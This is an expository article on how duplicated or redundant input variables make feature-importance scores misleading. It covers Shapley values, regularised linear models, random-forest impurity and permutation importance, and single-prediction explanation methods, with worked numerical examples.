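# Redundant variables and explanation: how duplicated inputs hide their importance

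## What redundant variables are and why removing one can mislead

A classifier is a function that takes the values of several input variables, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and returns a class or a score for each possible class. Modern classifiers learn this function from examples, and the result is usually too complicated to read directly, so researchers have built methods that score each variable by its importance. Many of the most widely used methods remove a variable and measure what changes. They can mislead when a variable is redundant, meaning that one or more other variables already supply its information about the class. If two variables supply the same information, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both can appear unimportant even when the classifier uses that information.

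Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate this in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the Boolean expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. If the first value is hidden, the result of (something OR 1) is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The second value seems irrelevant by the same reasoning, which leads to the conclusion that neither input had anything to do with the answer. They were criticizing two existing methods, one of which Kononenko had co-written. Both methods scored a variable by the difference between the actual prediction and the average prediction when that variable alone takes other values. They called this approach "myopic".

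### Predictions with some variables hidden

We can state the failure exactly using the value function v(S), which is the classifier's expected output when we know only the variables in a set S. For (1 OR 1), knowing either value guarantees an output of 1, so v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1,2}) = 1. If we know neither value and the four possible inputs are equally likely, v(∅) = 3/4, because three of them produce a 1.

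Removing one variable at a time gives the first variable a score of v({1,2}) − v({2}) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the second also scores 0. Yet the two values together moved the prediction from 3/4 to 1, so the scores add up to 0 when the change to explain is 1/4. To fix this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered every subset of the variables, which gives each of the two a Shapley value of 1/8 (a fair share, in a sense borrowed from game theory).

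The two variables in this example are independent over the four possible inputs, so neither is a copy of the other. For the input (1, 0), hiding the first value lowers the expected output from 1 to 1/2. The redundancy comes from the OR function at one particular input. Redundancy can also come from the data, when several variables measure the same thing. This kind is more troublesome because it can affect every case at once.

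A local explanation covers one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The same notation works for both. In a global explanation, v(S) is the accuracy the classifier reaches over many cases when it has only the variables in S. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 published methods into this scheme. The methods differ in how they hide variables, which model output they use, and how they summarise the results as one score per variable. Many of them calculate that score by removing each variable individually, so they have the same problem with (1 OR 1).

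Hiding a variable takes some contrivance, because most classifiers will not run with an input missing. There are three main ways to do it:

- **Replace its value** with a fixed one, such as zero, the average, or a grey pixel in an image.
- **Shuffle its values** among the cases, so that each case gets a value from some other case. The resulting rise in the fixed model's error is the variable's permutation importance. For a single prediction, the equivalent is to average the output over many substituted values.
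- **Retrain without it.** The rise in error is then the variable's retraining importance, or LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out".

The method used to remove a variable can completely change how important it appears. Let X1 be a fair coin flip, let X2 be an exact copy of it, and let the class equal both. Suppose a trained model uses the rule "X1 OR X2", which is always right on this data because only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. If X1 is set to 0 in every case, the rule returns X2 and accuracy stays at 100%. If X1 is set to 1, the rule always outputs 1 and is right half the time. If X1 is shuffled, the rule is right whenever the class is 1 but wrong in half the cases where it is 0, so accuracy is 75%. If the model is retrained on X2 alone, accuracy is 100%. The losses of 50 and 25 percentage points reflect how this particular rule handles inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

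### Copies, near-copies and redundancy with a set

An exact copy is a variable identical to another. A near-copy is identical except for small noise, which makes one variable more informative than the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example Y = X1 and X2 = X1 + noise, where Y is the outcome to predict. X2 predicts Y well on its own but adds nothing once X1 is known, whereas X1 still adds information when X2 is known because X1 is free of the noise. This difference disappears as the noise shrinks to zero, and at that point, according to *MCIR* (2026), statistical dependence alone cannot identify which variable is the original. One must then use outside knowledge or treat the pair as a group.

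Often both variables are noisy readings of something nobody observes directly, like two thermometers in one room. Each reading then adds a little to the other, because averaging the two cancels some of the noise. Suppose the true quantity has variance 1 and each reading adds independent noise of variance s. The best linear prediction from one reading explains 1/(1 + s) of the true quantity's variance, and the best from both explains 1/(1 + s/2). With s = 1 these are 1/2 and 2/3, so removing either reading lowers the explained share by 1/6. The two removal scores add up to 1/3, half of the pair's joint value of 2/3. In general they add up to a share s/(1 + s) of the joint value, which is one eleventh when s = 0.1 and zero when the readings are exact copies. Improving both instruments therefore makes each look less important. A forecasting experiment in *TempShap* (2026) had this structure,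 with two equally noisy copies of one signal among six variables of pure noise. When variables were removed one at a time, the pair's removal scores added up to about half of its joint value.

A variable can also be redundant with a set of others without correlating strongly with any one of them. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent coin flips, X3 is 1 exactly when they differ (the XOR function), and the class equals X3.

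| X1 | X2 | X3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X1 and X2 together determine X3, so a classifier retrained without X3 can still be right every time. Checking the variables in pairs would not reveal this redundancy, because X3 has zero correlation with each of the other two.

Prat Masramon and Belanche Muñoz (2005), in *Toward better feature weighting algorithms*, made this argument against definitions of redundancy based on correlation. Their own example does not quite work: the redundant variable in their truth table, which they describe as uncorrelated with the other two, in fact has a correlation of about −0.58 with each. The definition they adopt does not depend on that example. A variable is redundant if the other variables include a Markov blanket for it, meaning a set that, once known, leaves the variable with nothing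 further to tell about the class or about any remaining variable. (For explaining a classifier, the part about the class is what counts.)

This kind of redundancy routinely arises from how programmers encode categories. To feed a four-valued variable such as colour to a neural network, they commonly replace it with four indicators, one per colour, and set the matching one to 1 and the rest to 0. As *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) points out, any three of the indicators determine the fourth. A test of what each indicator adds to the other three will therefore reject all four. If the colours are equally common, the correlation between any two indicators is only −1/3.

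Conversely, two variables can be highly correlated without either being redundant. Suppose the variables are people's weights in January and February, with a standard deviation of 10 kg in January, and the class is whether each person gained or lost weight, always by exactly 1 kg. If gains and losses are equally common and unrelated to starting weight, the two variables have a correlation of about 0.995. If the January weights are also normally distributed, they predict the class no better than chance on their own, and the February weights alone are right about 54% of the time, but the two together always determine the class. Dropping one variable from every pair with a correlation above 0.95 would therefore remove nearly all the information about the class.

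### Strong and weak relevance

Redundancy makes it hard to define when a variable matters at all. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) tried four definitions of relevance on one example with five binary variables. The class is X1 XOR X2. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 the opposite of X3, which leaves eight possible cases, all equally likely. Predicting the class requires X1 and either X2 or X4, while X3 and X5 are useless.

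None of the four definitions gave that result. Under one, a variable is relevant if it shifts the odds of the class on its own. No variable qualified, because under XOR a single value leaves the odds even. Under another, all five were relevant, and under the remaining two, only X1 was. One of these two requires a variable to add information once all the others are known, and X2 and X4 both fail because each provides the same information as the other. X2, one of the two variables that determine the class, is therefore treated the same as X3, which is noise.

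They solved this by defining two degrees of relevance, which Kohavi and John later stated in terms of the best classifier possible with full knowledge of the probabilities. A variable is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes that classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone does no harm but adding it to some smaller set of variables would help. Otherwise it is irrelevant. In the example, X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant, even though X3 and X5 duplicate each other as fully as X2 and X4 do.

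A useful variable and its exact copy are both weakly relevant, because each helps only when the other is absent. Removing one variable at a time tests only for strong relevance, even with more data or the best possible classifier. The test gives zero for both X2 and X3, so it cannot distinguish X2, which is weakly relevant, from X3, which is irrelevant.

### Three questions with different answers

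Whether a zero is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers and a model that predicts a disease from them. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or whether the best predictions require measuring a particular biomarker. A third question, for someone auditing the model, is which biomarkers its output depends on.

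When two inputs are exact copies, models can make the same predictions but use the inputs differently. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example in which X2 = X1 and the outcome equals both. One model returns x2 and the other returns the average, ½x1 + ½x2, so their predictions are identical on all real data.

| Question | Model returning x2 | Model returning the average |
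|---|---|---|
| Which variables does the model use? | Only X2 | Both |
| Which carry information about the outcome? | Both, equally | Both, equally |
| Which could one drop, if one may retrain? | Either, but not both | Either, but not both |

Only the answer about use depends on the model. Changing x1 from 0 to 2 while holding x2 at 0 moves the averaging model's output from 0 to 1, which shows that the model uses X1. No real case looks like (2, 0), so the model's predictions on real data can't show whether it uses X1. Finding out requires looking inside the model or giving it artificial inputs.

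Whether a variable can be dropped without hurting predictions also depends on the kind of model being trained. In another of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, X2 is the square of X1 and the outcome equals X2. Since X1 determines X2, X2 carries no extra information. But a linear model cannot compute the square of X1, so dropping X2 ruins its predictions.

Much of the disagreement over importance scores comes from confusing these questions. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) separate how much a variable contributes to a prediction from whether it is redundant given the other variables. A variable can contribute and still be redundant. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) takes genes as an example. Genes in one biological pathway tend to rise and fall together, and a biologist who wants to know which genes carry the signal may rightly want to credit all of them. Someone designing a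 cheap diagnostic test wants the shortest list of genes that works, so most of those same genes are unnecessary.

If retraining without each copy in turn gives both an importance of zero, the designer of the test can correctly conclude that either copy can be dropped as long as the other is kept. Dropping both would remove all the information the two variables carried.

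## What a trained classifier does with a duplicated variable

Models can divide their reliance between exact copies of a variable differently and still make the same predictions on real data, so the learning algorithm determines the division through its penalties, tie-breaking rules or random starting point. An explanation of the trained model describes that division. Depending on the algorithm, the same duplicated signal can look like two moderately important variables or like one important variable and one useless one.

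### Linear models

A linear classifier multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a class from the total. If X2 is a copy of X1, their weights w1 and w2 affect the total only through their sum b. With b = 1, the pairs (1, 0), (½, ½) and (10, −9) give the same predictions on real data, but changing x1 alone by one unit changes the total by 1, ½ or 10, respectively.

Most practitioners add a penalty on large weights, and the split between the copies depends on which penalty they use. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. For a combined weight of b = 1, that sum is 0.5 for an even split, 0.68 for (0.8, 0.2) and 1 for (1, 0), so each copy gets b/2. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in all three cases and larger only when the two weights have opposite signs. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*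 (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves both results in general form. Any strictly convex penalty (one that curves upward with no straight stretches) gives identical variables identical weights. Under the absolute-value penalty, any division of the combined weight between the two copies is optimal, including giving it all to one. The lasso solution a user sees therefore depends on the software.

Duplicating a variable also increases its influence on ridge regression's predictions, even though each copy gets less weight than the variable would alone. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* states that each of k identical variables gets 1/k of the weight that one would get alone, but this is exact only when the penalty is negligible. Splitting a weight b evenly between two copies reduces its penalty from b² to b²/2, so the best total weight is larger. For example, suppose a standardised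 variable would have a weight of 1 without a penalty, and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by 1. Alone, the variable gets a weight of 1/2, while two copies get 1/3 each, for a total of 2/3. The lasso's total weight does not change, and Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, notes that a repeated variable makes the lasso's individual weights unstable without affecting its predictions.

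In practice, near-copies are more common than exact copies. The lasso tends to keep one variable from a highly correlated group and, as Zou and Hastie put it, "does not care which one is selected". *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) notes that small changes in the training data can change which variable is kept. Zou and Hastie had gene data in mind, where a study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples. A lasso model may keep one gene from a correlated pathway and give the rest a weight of zero. Those zeros are poor evidence that the other genes are unrelated to the disease.

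Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds the absolute and squared penalties together. When a total weight b is split between two identical copies, the absolute penalty is the same for every split, while the squared penalty is smallest when each copy gets b/2. The absolute penalty can still remove a useless group. Zou and Hastie also proved that if two standardised variables have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the weights differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ times the sum of the absolute outcomes, where λ is the strength of the squared penalty. The square root is 1 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.1 at 0.995 and zero for exact copies. They call this tendency of near-copies to get similar weights the grouping effect.

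The grouping effect keeps every variable in the pathway in the model, but it splits the weight among them. If ten copies share a total weight of 1, each has 0.1, and a list sorted by weight puts all ten below a single uncopied variable with a weight of 0.2.

### Naive Bayes, trees, neighbours and networks

Other learners have no explicit weight to divide, and copies affect them in less obvious ways. *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, 2008) is the source of one of the "myopic" methods that Štrumbelj and Kononenko later criticised. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko trained several kinds of classifier on data with duplicated variables, and the copies affected each kind differently.

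A naive Bayes classifier counts a duplicated variable once for each copy. It treats the variables as independent once the class is known, so it multiplies together the odds that each one contributes. Suppose one variable favours class 1 by 4 to 1 and the classes are otherwise equally likely. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 80%. Adding an exact copy raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the probability to 94%, although the copy adds no new evidence. If another variable favours class 0 by 6 to 1, the classifier predicts class 0 without the copy and class 1 with it. Removing variables one at a time still shows the full importance of each copy, because the model uses both. Leaving out one copy's factor reduces the odds from 16 to 4, the same fourfold drop that the original variable would show alone.

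A decision tree used only one copy on any path. A tree classifies a case by a series of tests, each on one variable. Once it has tested a yes-or-no variable, all cases in a given branch share the same value of that variable and of its copy, so testing the copy there cannot separate them further. Hiding the tested copy changes the output and hiding the other does nothing. Another branch of the same tree may happen to use the other copy, since the two tie whenever the algorithm compares them. (Gradient boosting, which grows trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, tends to concentrate on one copy.)

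In nearest neighbours, which gives a case the class of the most similar training cases, the copy distorted the distances. The squared difference in the duplicated variable is counted twice, which has the same effect as stretching that axis by √2. Suppose one training case differs from the new case only by 1 on the duplicated variable, and another differs only by 1.2 on some other variable. The first case is nearer without the copy, but the copy increases its distance to 1.41, so the second becomes nearer and the prediction may change. As with naive Bayes, duplication alters the classifier itself, and a correct explanation should reflect that.

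The neural network was the least predictable. It used both copies of one variable but barely used the second copy of another. Nothing in the data distinguishes the copies, so the asymmetry has to come from training. Networks start from random weights, and plain gradient descent adjusts the weights on two identical inputs by identical amounts at every step. The difference between a hidden unit's two weights therefore stays the same throughout training, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. As a result, small starting weights lead to nearly equal use of both copies, while larger ones can lead to unequal use.

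### Impurity importance in random forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. It grows each tree on a random resample of the data. At each node (a point where the tree tests a variable), it draws K variables at random and splits on the best of them. This randomness gives every copy of a duplicated variable a chance to be used somewhere in the forest, but it also makes the forest's built-in importance score depend on K.

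That score, impurity importance, measures how much each variable helps to separate the classes. The impurity of a node is a measure of how mixed its cases are, such as the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the proportions of each class. A node with only one class has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even mix of two classes has 1 bit. Each split lowers the impurity by some amount. To score a variable, one takes every node that splits on it, multiplies the decrease by the share of cases that reach the node, adds up the results within each tree and averages over the trees. (Forest software often offers permutation importance as an alternative.)

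Breiman and colleagues, who invented the single-tree version, knew that one variable could mask another. A variable that is always a close second choice for the split never appears in the tree and scores zero, even though a tree grown without the masking variable might use it heavily and be nearly as good. In 1984 they therefore credited every variable at every node with the decrease from its "surrogate split", the split on that variable that best matches the one the tree made. An exact copy of the variable the tree used gets full credit. Forest scores no longer use surrogate splits and count only the splits the trees make.

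Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, worked out what the score measures in an idealised forest. In his totally randomized trees, K = 1, so each node splits on a variable drawn at random from those not yet used on the path. It has one branch for each value, and growth stops only when the path has used all p variables. With unlimited data and unlimited trees, the score of variable Xj is

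Imp(Xj) = Σₖ 1/[C(p, k) · (p − k)] · Σ_B I(Xj; Y | B)

Here k runs from 0 to p − 1, B runs over all sets of k other variables, and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from p. I(Xj; Y | B) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Xj reduces the uncertainty about the class Y once B is known. The weights for each value of k sum to 1/p, so every k counts equally. These are the weights of the Shapley value, because a path through a totally randomized tree takes the variables in random order. In this Shapley value, v(S) is the information that the variables in S carry about the class.

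Louppe proved that these scores add up to the information that all the variables jointly carry, and that a score is zero only if the variable is irrelevant. A useful variable and its copy are each weakly relevant, so neither can score zero. If the pair carries 1 bit and there are no other variables, each scores ½.

With limited data, even irrelevant variables get positive scores. In a simulation with 120 cases and five variables unrelated to the class, Louppe found no score near zero. The variables with the most distinct values scored nearly three times as much as a binary one, so a small positive score in a real forest does not prove that a variable is relevant.

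### How choosing the best split masks a near-copy

Real forests rarely use K = 1, because random splits waste data on useless variables. Louppe shows the consequence of a larger K with a variable X1 that predicts the class perfectly and a slightly noisy copy, X2. Suppose, for example, that the class is a fair coin flip and X2 disagrees with X1 in 1% of cases. Then X1 carries 1 bit of information about the class and X2 carries 0.919 bits. X1 adds the remaining 0.081 bits once X2 is known, but X2 adds nothing once X1 is known.

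With random splits, each variable comes first in half the trees. X1 scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.081 = 0.540 and X2 scores ½ × 0.919 = 0.460. With K = 2, the tree compares both variables at the first node and always picks X1. The resulting branches are pure, so the tree never splits on X2. X1 therefore scores 1 and X2 scores 0, the same score an irrelevant variable would get.

Adding a variable of pure noise reduces the masking of X2. If K stays at 2, the first node compares two of the three variables, and in a third of the trees those two are X2 and the noise. These trees split on X2 first, so its score rises from 0 to 0.306 and X1's falls to 0.694. With totally random splits, the noise variable would have changed neither score. So in an ordinary forest, the apparent importance of a near-copy depends partly on how many useless variables are in the data. Resampling the data also weakens the masking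 a little, since X2 may by chance match the class as well as X1 does in some resamples.

Masking can occur even when variables are not near-copies, as Louppe demonstrated with a seven-segment display of the digits 0 to 9. Each segment is an on-or-off variable, the digit is the class, and all ten digits are equally likely. Together, the segments identify the digit perfectly, so their scores add up to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The table gives Louppe's scores for three values of K. The last column gives the best possible accuracy without each segment, calculated by counting the digits that look alike when it is removed.

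| Segment | Random splits (K = 1) | Best of 2 (K = 2) | Best of 7 (K = 7) | Best accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (X1) | 0.412 | 0.362 | 0.306 | 90% |
| Upper left (X2) | 0.581 | 0.663 | 0.799 | 90% |
| Upper right (X3) | 0.531 | 0.512 | 0.475 | 80% |
| Middle (X4) | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.412 | 90% |
| Lower left (X5) | 0.656 | 0.731 | 0.835 | 80% |
| Lower right (X6) | 0.225 | 0.140 | 0.120 | 100% |
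| Bottom (X7) | 0.372 | 0.385 | 0.372 | 100% |

(The K = 1 column comes from the formula. A simulation with 10,000 trees agreed with it to within 0.004.)

With K = 7, only the upper-left and lower-left segments appear at the first node. Each carries 0.971 bits on its own. The middle segment carries almost as much, 0.881 bits, but it never appears at the first node, so its score includes only the information it adds after one of those two. Its score drops by about a quarter, and it falls behind the upper-right segment in the ranking.

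The bottom segment carries 0.881 bits on its own, but the other six determine it, so dropping it loses no information. The top segment is indispensable, because without it 1 and 7 look the same. The top segment scores slightly higher than the bottom one with random splits, and lower with K = 7. A designer couldn't tell from either set of scores which segment the display could do without. Louppe still considers it sensible to choose the best split when data are limited, but warns that a value of K tuned for accuracy can bias the scores.

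### What a copy does to everyone's score

Louppe proved that, in totally randomized trees, adding an exact copy of a variable generally does not halve its impurity importance. If there were p variables before the copy was added, each term of the duplicated variable's score is multiplied by (p − k)/(p + 1), where k is the number of other variables already known.

The factor is the probability that the copy comes after Xj when the variables are put in random order. Suppose k of the p original variables come before Xj. The copy is equally likely to go into any of the p + 1 gaps in their order, and p − k of those gaps come after Xj, so the probability is (p − k)/(p + 1). Xj keeps its credit only if the copy comes later, since otherwise the copy has already supplied the information. Xj therefore loses little credit when it comes early, but keeps only 1/(p + 1) of it when it comes last of the original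 variables.

On the digit display, copying the lower-left segment multiplies its first term by 7/8 and its last by 1/8. Its score falls 43%, from 0.656 to about 0.377. The two copies together score about 0.75, more than the single variable did, and the total stays at 3.32 bits, so the other six segments must lose about 0.1 between them. Louppe added more copies and found that with five or more extra ones, the lower-left segment, originally the most important of the seven, had the lowest score. With five extra copies, the formula gives each of the six identical variables a score of about 0.15, although together they score roughly 0.88 bits.

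Duplicating a variable can raise the scores of other variables. In their scores, the terms that leave out the duplicated variable shrink, while the terms that include it grow because a path can now reach the same information through the original, the copy or both. When the class is X1 XOR X2, each variable is useless until the other is known, and both score ½. After X1 is copied, X2 provides the full bit whenever at least one copy of X1 comes before it. This happens in two thirds of orders, so the score of X2 rises to 2/3. Each copy of X1 scores 1/6, which reduces the combined score of the copies from ½ to 1/3. X2 now looks more important, even though its relationship to the class has not changed.

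These results assume that the trees choose their splits at random. In an ordinary forest that compares K randomly chosen variables at each node, a copy also changes which trees grow. With ten variables and K = 3, each variable has a 30% chance of being a candidate at the first node. After one variable is duplicated, the chance that at least one of its two copies is a candidate is 49%, and the chance for each other variable falls to 27%. Louppe points out that this can improve accuracy if the duplicated variable is informative and encourage overfitting if it is irrelevant. If the algorithm compares all the variables at every node, the copy does not change the predictions.

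A variable can have a low total score because it carries little information or because many other variables share its information, so Louppe recommends breaking each score down by k, the number of other variables already known. The bottom segment's terms are large when few other segments are known and near zero when most are, as expected of a redundant variable. The lower-right segment contributes little at any k.

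## Hiding one variable from a fixed model

Unlike impurity importance, which exists only for trees, permutation importance works for any classifier, because it uses only the model's predictions and doesn't require retraining. Breiman introduced it in 2001 along with random forests. As defined earlier, it is the increase in the model's error when one variable's values are shuffled among the cases, usually averaged over several shuffles.

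Breiman tested each tree separately on its "out-of-bag" cases, the ones missing from the resample used to grow the tree. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three versions in common use across software packages. With unlimited data, two of them converge to the same value. The third shuffles the variable separately for each tree but measures the error of the whole forest, so part of the added error averages out. It converges to half that value when the variables are independent. When they are dependent, it can also rank them differently from the other two.

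### How copies shrink the score

For a linear model, a short calculation gives the score. Suppose the outcome equals the model's prediction plus noise that is unrelated to the variables. Shuffling X1 swaps its value x1 for a value x1′ from another case, which changes the prediction by w1(x1′ − x1), where w1 is the weight of X1. The average squared error therefore rises by

w1² · E(x1′ − x1)² = 2w1² · Var(X1)

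The factor of 2 appears because x1 and x1′ both vary. Replacing x1 with the average would cost only half as much.

A variable with weight b scores 2b²Var(X). If the learning algorithm splits that weight evenly between two copies, each scores 2(b/2)²Var(X), a quarter of the original. With k copies, each scores 1/k² of the original, and together they score 1/k. Ten copies therefore score 1% each and 10% in total, although the model's predictions on real data are the same as before. Shuffling all ten copies in the same order would restore the full score.

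Splitting the weight differently changes the scores. For b = 1 and a variance of 1, weights of (1, 0) give scores of 2 and 0, (½, ½) gives ½ and ½, and (10, −9) gives 200 and 162.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, extended the calculation to variables that are correlated but not identical. Take two normally distributed variables with variance 1 and correlation c, each with covariance t with the outcome. If both have weight w in the best model, the covariance of either one with the outcome is w + cw. Setting this equal to t gives w = t/(1 + c), so each variable scores

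2(t/(1 + c))²

The score is 2t² when the variables are uncorrelated and falls to a quarter of that as c approaches 1, which matches the result for copies. For p variables that all have correlation c with each other, the score is 2(t/(1 − c + pc))². With t = 0.7 and c = 0.5, this is 0.44 for two variables and 0.001 for 62. Gregorutti and colleagues proved these formulas for the best possible model. They also trained random forests on simulated data, and the forests' average scores followed the same curves.

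A weaker variable can outrank both members of the pair. An independent variable with covariance t3 scores 2t3², which is higher than the pair's scores whenever t3 is greater than t/(1 + c). At c = 0.9, that threshold is only 53% of the pair's covariance with the outcome. In one of Gregorutti and colleagues' examples, the two correlated variables have t = 0.7 and c = 0.9, and four independent variables have a covariance of 0.6. The formula gives 0.27 for each of the correlated variables and 0.72 for each of the independent ones. The two most informative variables therefore rank below the other four, just above the noise.

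Negative correlation has the opposite effect. At c = −0.5 the score is 8t², four times what an uncorrelated variable would get, because the model needs both variables to separate the signal from movements that cancel. Even a high positive correlation doesn't imply a low score. The January and February weights described earlier have a correlation of +0.995, but a classifier that checks which is larger falls from perfect accuracy to roughly chance when either weight is shuffled.

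### Deleting the lowest variable and ranking again

Because a variable's score depends on which others are present, Gregorutti and colleagues recommend recomputing it after every deletion. Their procedure, recursive feature elimination, trains a forest, computes permutation importance, deletes the variable with the lowest score and repeats with the rest. The simpler alternative ranks the variables once and deletes them in that order.

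In the example above, deleting one of the two correlated variables raises the other's weight from 0.37 to 0.7 and its score from 0.27 to 0.98. It now ranks above the four independent variables, so recursive elimination keeps it until the end, whereas the original ranking puts it fifth.

The two procedures were compared on five kinds of simulated data, with 100 runs of each. The table shows the average test error when each procedure had to select five variables.

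| Simulated data | Ranking recomputed | Ranking computed once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 useful variables with little correlation, 194 irrelevant | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 2 correlated blocks of 100 useful variables, 50 irrelevant | 11.5% | 18.7% |
| 4 correlated blocks of 15 useful variables, 10 independent useful ones, 430 irrelevant | 20.7% | 27.0% |
| 20 blocks of 40 variables, one variable per block determining the class | 46.2% | 46.1% |
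| 6 correlated blocks of 5 or 15 useful variables, 50 irrelevant, numerical outcome | 0.681 (squared error) | 0.778 (squared error) |

Recomputing helped in three of the five settings. It made little difference where correlations were small, or where the problem was so hard that both procedures did only slightly better than guessing. When the procedures could choose how many variables to keep, their errors were about equal in all five settings, but recomputing could still give a shorter list. On the data with two useful blocks, it kept fewer than 20 variables, while the other procedure kept about 60.

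The difference was much larger on real satellite data. The task was to identify the type of soil or crop at the centre of a 3 × 3 square of pixels, using four spectral bands for each pixel, 36 variables in all. With five variables, recursive elimination had an error rate of 13% and the fixed ranking had one of 48%. The ten highest places in the fixed ranking never included a variable from one of the four bands, so it had lost that band's information entirely. (An earlier comparison by Svetnik and colleagues, also on real data, had favoured the fixed ranking.)

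Recursive elimination can find a short list of variables that predicts well. It is much less useful for explaining an existing model, because each deletion produces a new forest and the final scores describe the last one. The variable deleted from a correlated pair may also have been as informative as the one that was kept.

### Hiding a value in a single prediction

EXPLAIN, the "myopic" method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008, applies the same idea to one case at a time. From the actual prediction it subtracts the average prediction over all possible values of a variable Ai:

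score of Ai = p(y | x) − Σₛ P(Ai = aₛ) · p(y | x with Ai = aₛ)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to class y for case x, and P(Ai = aₛ) is how often the value aₛ occurs in the data. For a numerical variable, EXPLAIN divides the range into intervals and uses their midpoints. The 2008 version can compare log-odds or information instead of probabilities.

*Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) gives an example in which EXPLAIN succeeds. Four binary variables, A1 to A4, are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the class is A1 XOR A2 XOR A3, so A4 is irrelevant. A perfect model gives the right class a probability of 1. Hiding any one of the first three variables lowers this to 0.5, so each scores 0.5, and A4 scores 0. EXPLAIN thus detects variables that matter only in combination with others. However, the scores add up to 1.5, while knowing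 all the values raises the probability only from 0.5 to 1.

It fails when the class is A1 AND (A2 = A3). Consider the case (0, 0, 1, 0), which a perfect model assigns to class 0 with certainty:

| Hidden variable | What still settles the class | Probability of class 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 and A3 differ | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | A1 is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | A1 is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A4 | Both of these | 1 | 0 |

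Every variable gets a score of zero, including the three that determine the class. As with (1 OR 1), the case has two separate reasons for its class, and hiding one variable can remove only one of them. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko pointed out this weakness themselves, and Robnik-Šikonja later described it as a failure to detect disjunctions and redundancies.

At (1, 0, 1, 0), by contrast, only the difference between A2 and A3 keeps the case in class 0, and hiding either of them gives a score of 0.5. Permutation importance averages over all cases and gives A1, A2 and A3 a loss of 25 percentage points each.

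How much the scores shrink also depends on what we measure. If we apply EXPLAIN's difference to the output of a linear model, each of k copies with weight b/k scores (b/k)(x − x̄), where x̄ is the variable's average. Each copy gets 1/k of the score the variable would get alone, and together the copies keep the full b(x − x̄). The 1/k² in permutation importance comes from squaring the error.

### A model with 97% accuracy and no important variables

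Copies get small but nonzero scores in a linear model, while in a classifier that uses voting they can score exactly zero. Suppose the class is a coin flip, three variables are copies of it, and the model predicts whichever value the majority of them have. Shuffling one variable never changes the prediction, because the other two still agree and form a majority. All three therefore score zero, even though shuffling them together would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

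*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows a similar effect on real data. The data describe breast tumours by 30 measurements of their cell nuclei. Many of the measurements overlap, since a nucleus with a large radius also has a large perimeter and area. A random forest of 100 trees correctly classified 97% of the test cases as malignant or benign. On the training cases, shuffling a single variable reduced accuracy by at most 0.012, or about five of the 426 cases. On the test cases, the changes in accuracy looked like chance.

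Taken one at a time, no variable seems to matter, even though the model is nearly always right. The example then groups the variables by their rank correlation and keeps one from each group. A new forest trained on this smaller set again reached 97% accuracy, so the discarded variables were unnecessary as long as one from each group remained. The near-zero scores alone were not enough to establish this, since by the same reasoning every variable could have been discarded.

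The remedy involves some judgement. The developers picked the cut-off for the groups by looking at a diagram, and the code keeps the first variable in each group. Grouping by pairwise correlation would also go wrong on the earlier XOR and body-weight examples.

Part of the problem is that accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes. If the forest's vote for "malignant" falls from 95% to 80%, accuracy stays the same. Gregorutti and colleagues describe a version of permutation importance that measures the average squared change in the log-odds, so it includes changes that leave the predicted class the same. For a model whose log-odds are a sum of one term per variable, a variable's score is twice the variance of its term. This version avoids the exact zeros, but if a term is divided evenly among k copies of a variable, each copy still gets only 1/k² of the original score.

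### When shuffling exaggerates importance

Correlated variables can also get scores that are too high. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of twelve variables plus noise. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Shuffling in the true equation would give the first correlated variable (X1) and the first independent one (X5) the same score, 2 × 5² = 50. In the forests, the correlated variables scored far higher than their independent counterparts, especially when each split compared only a few candidate variables.

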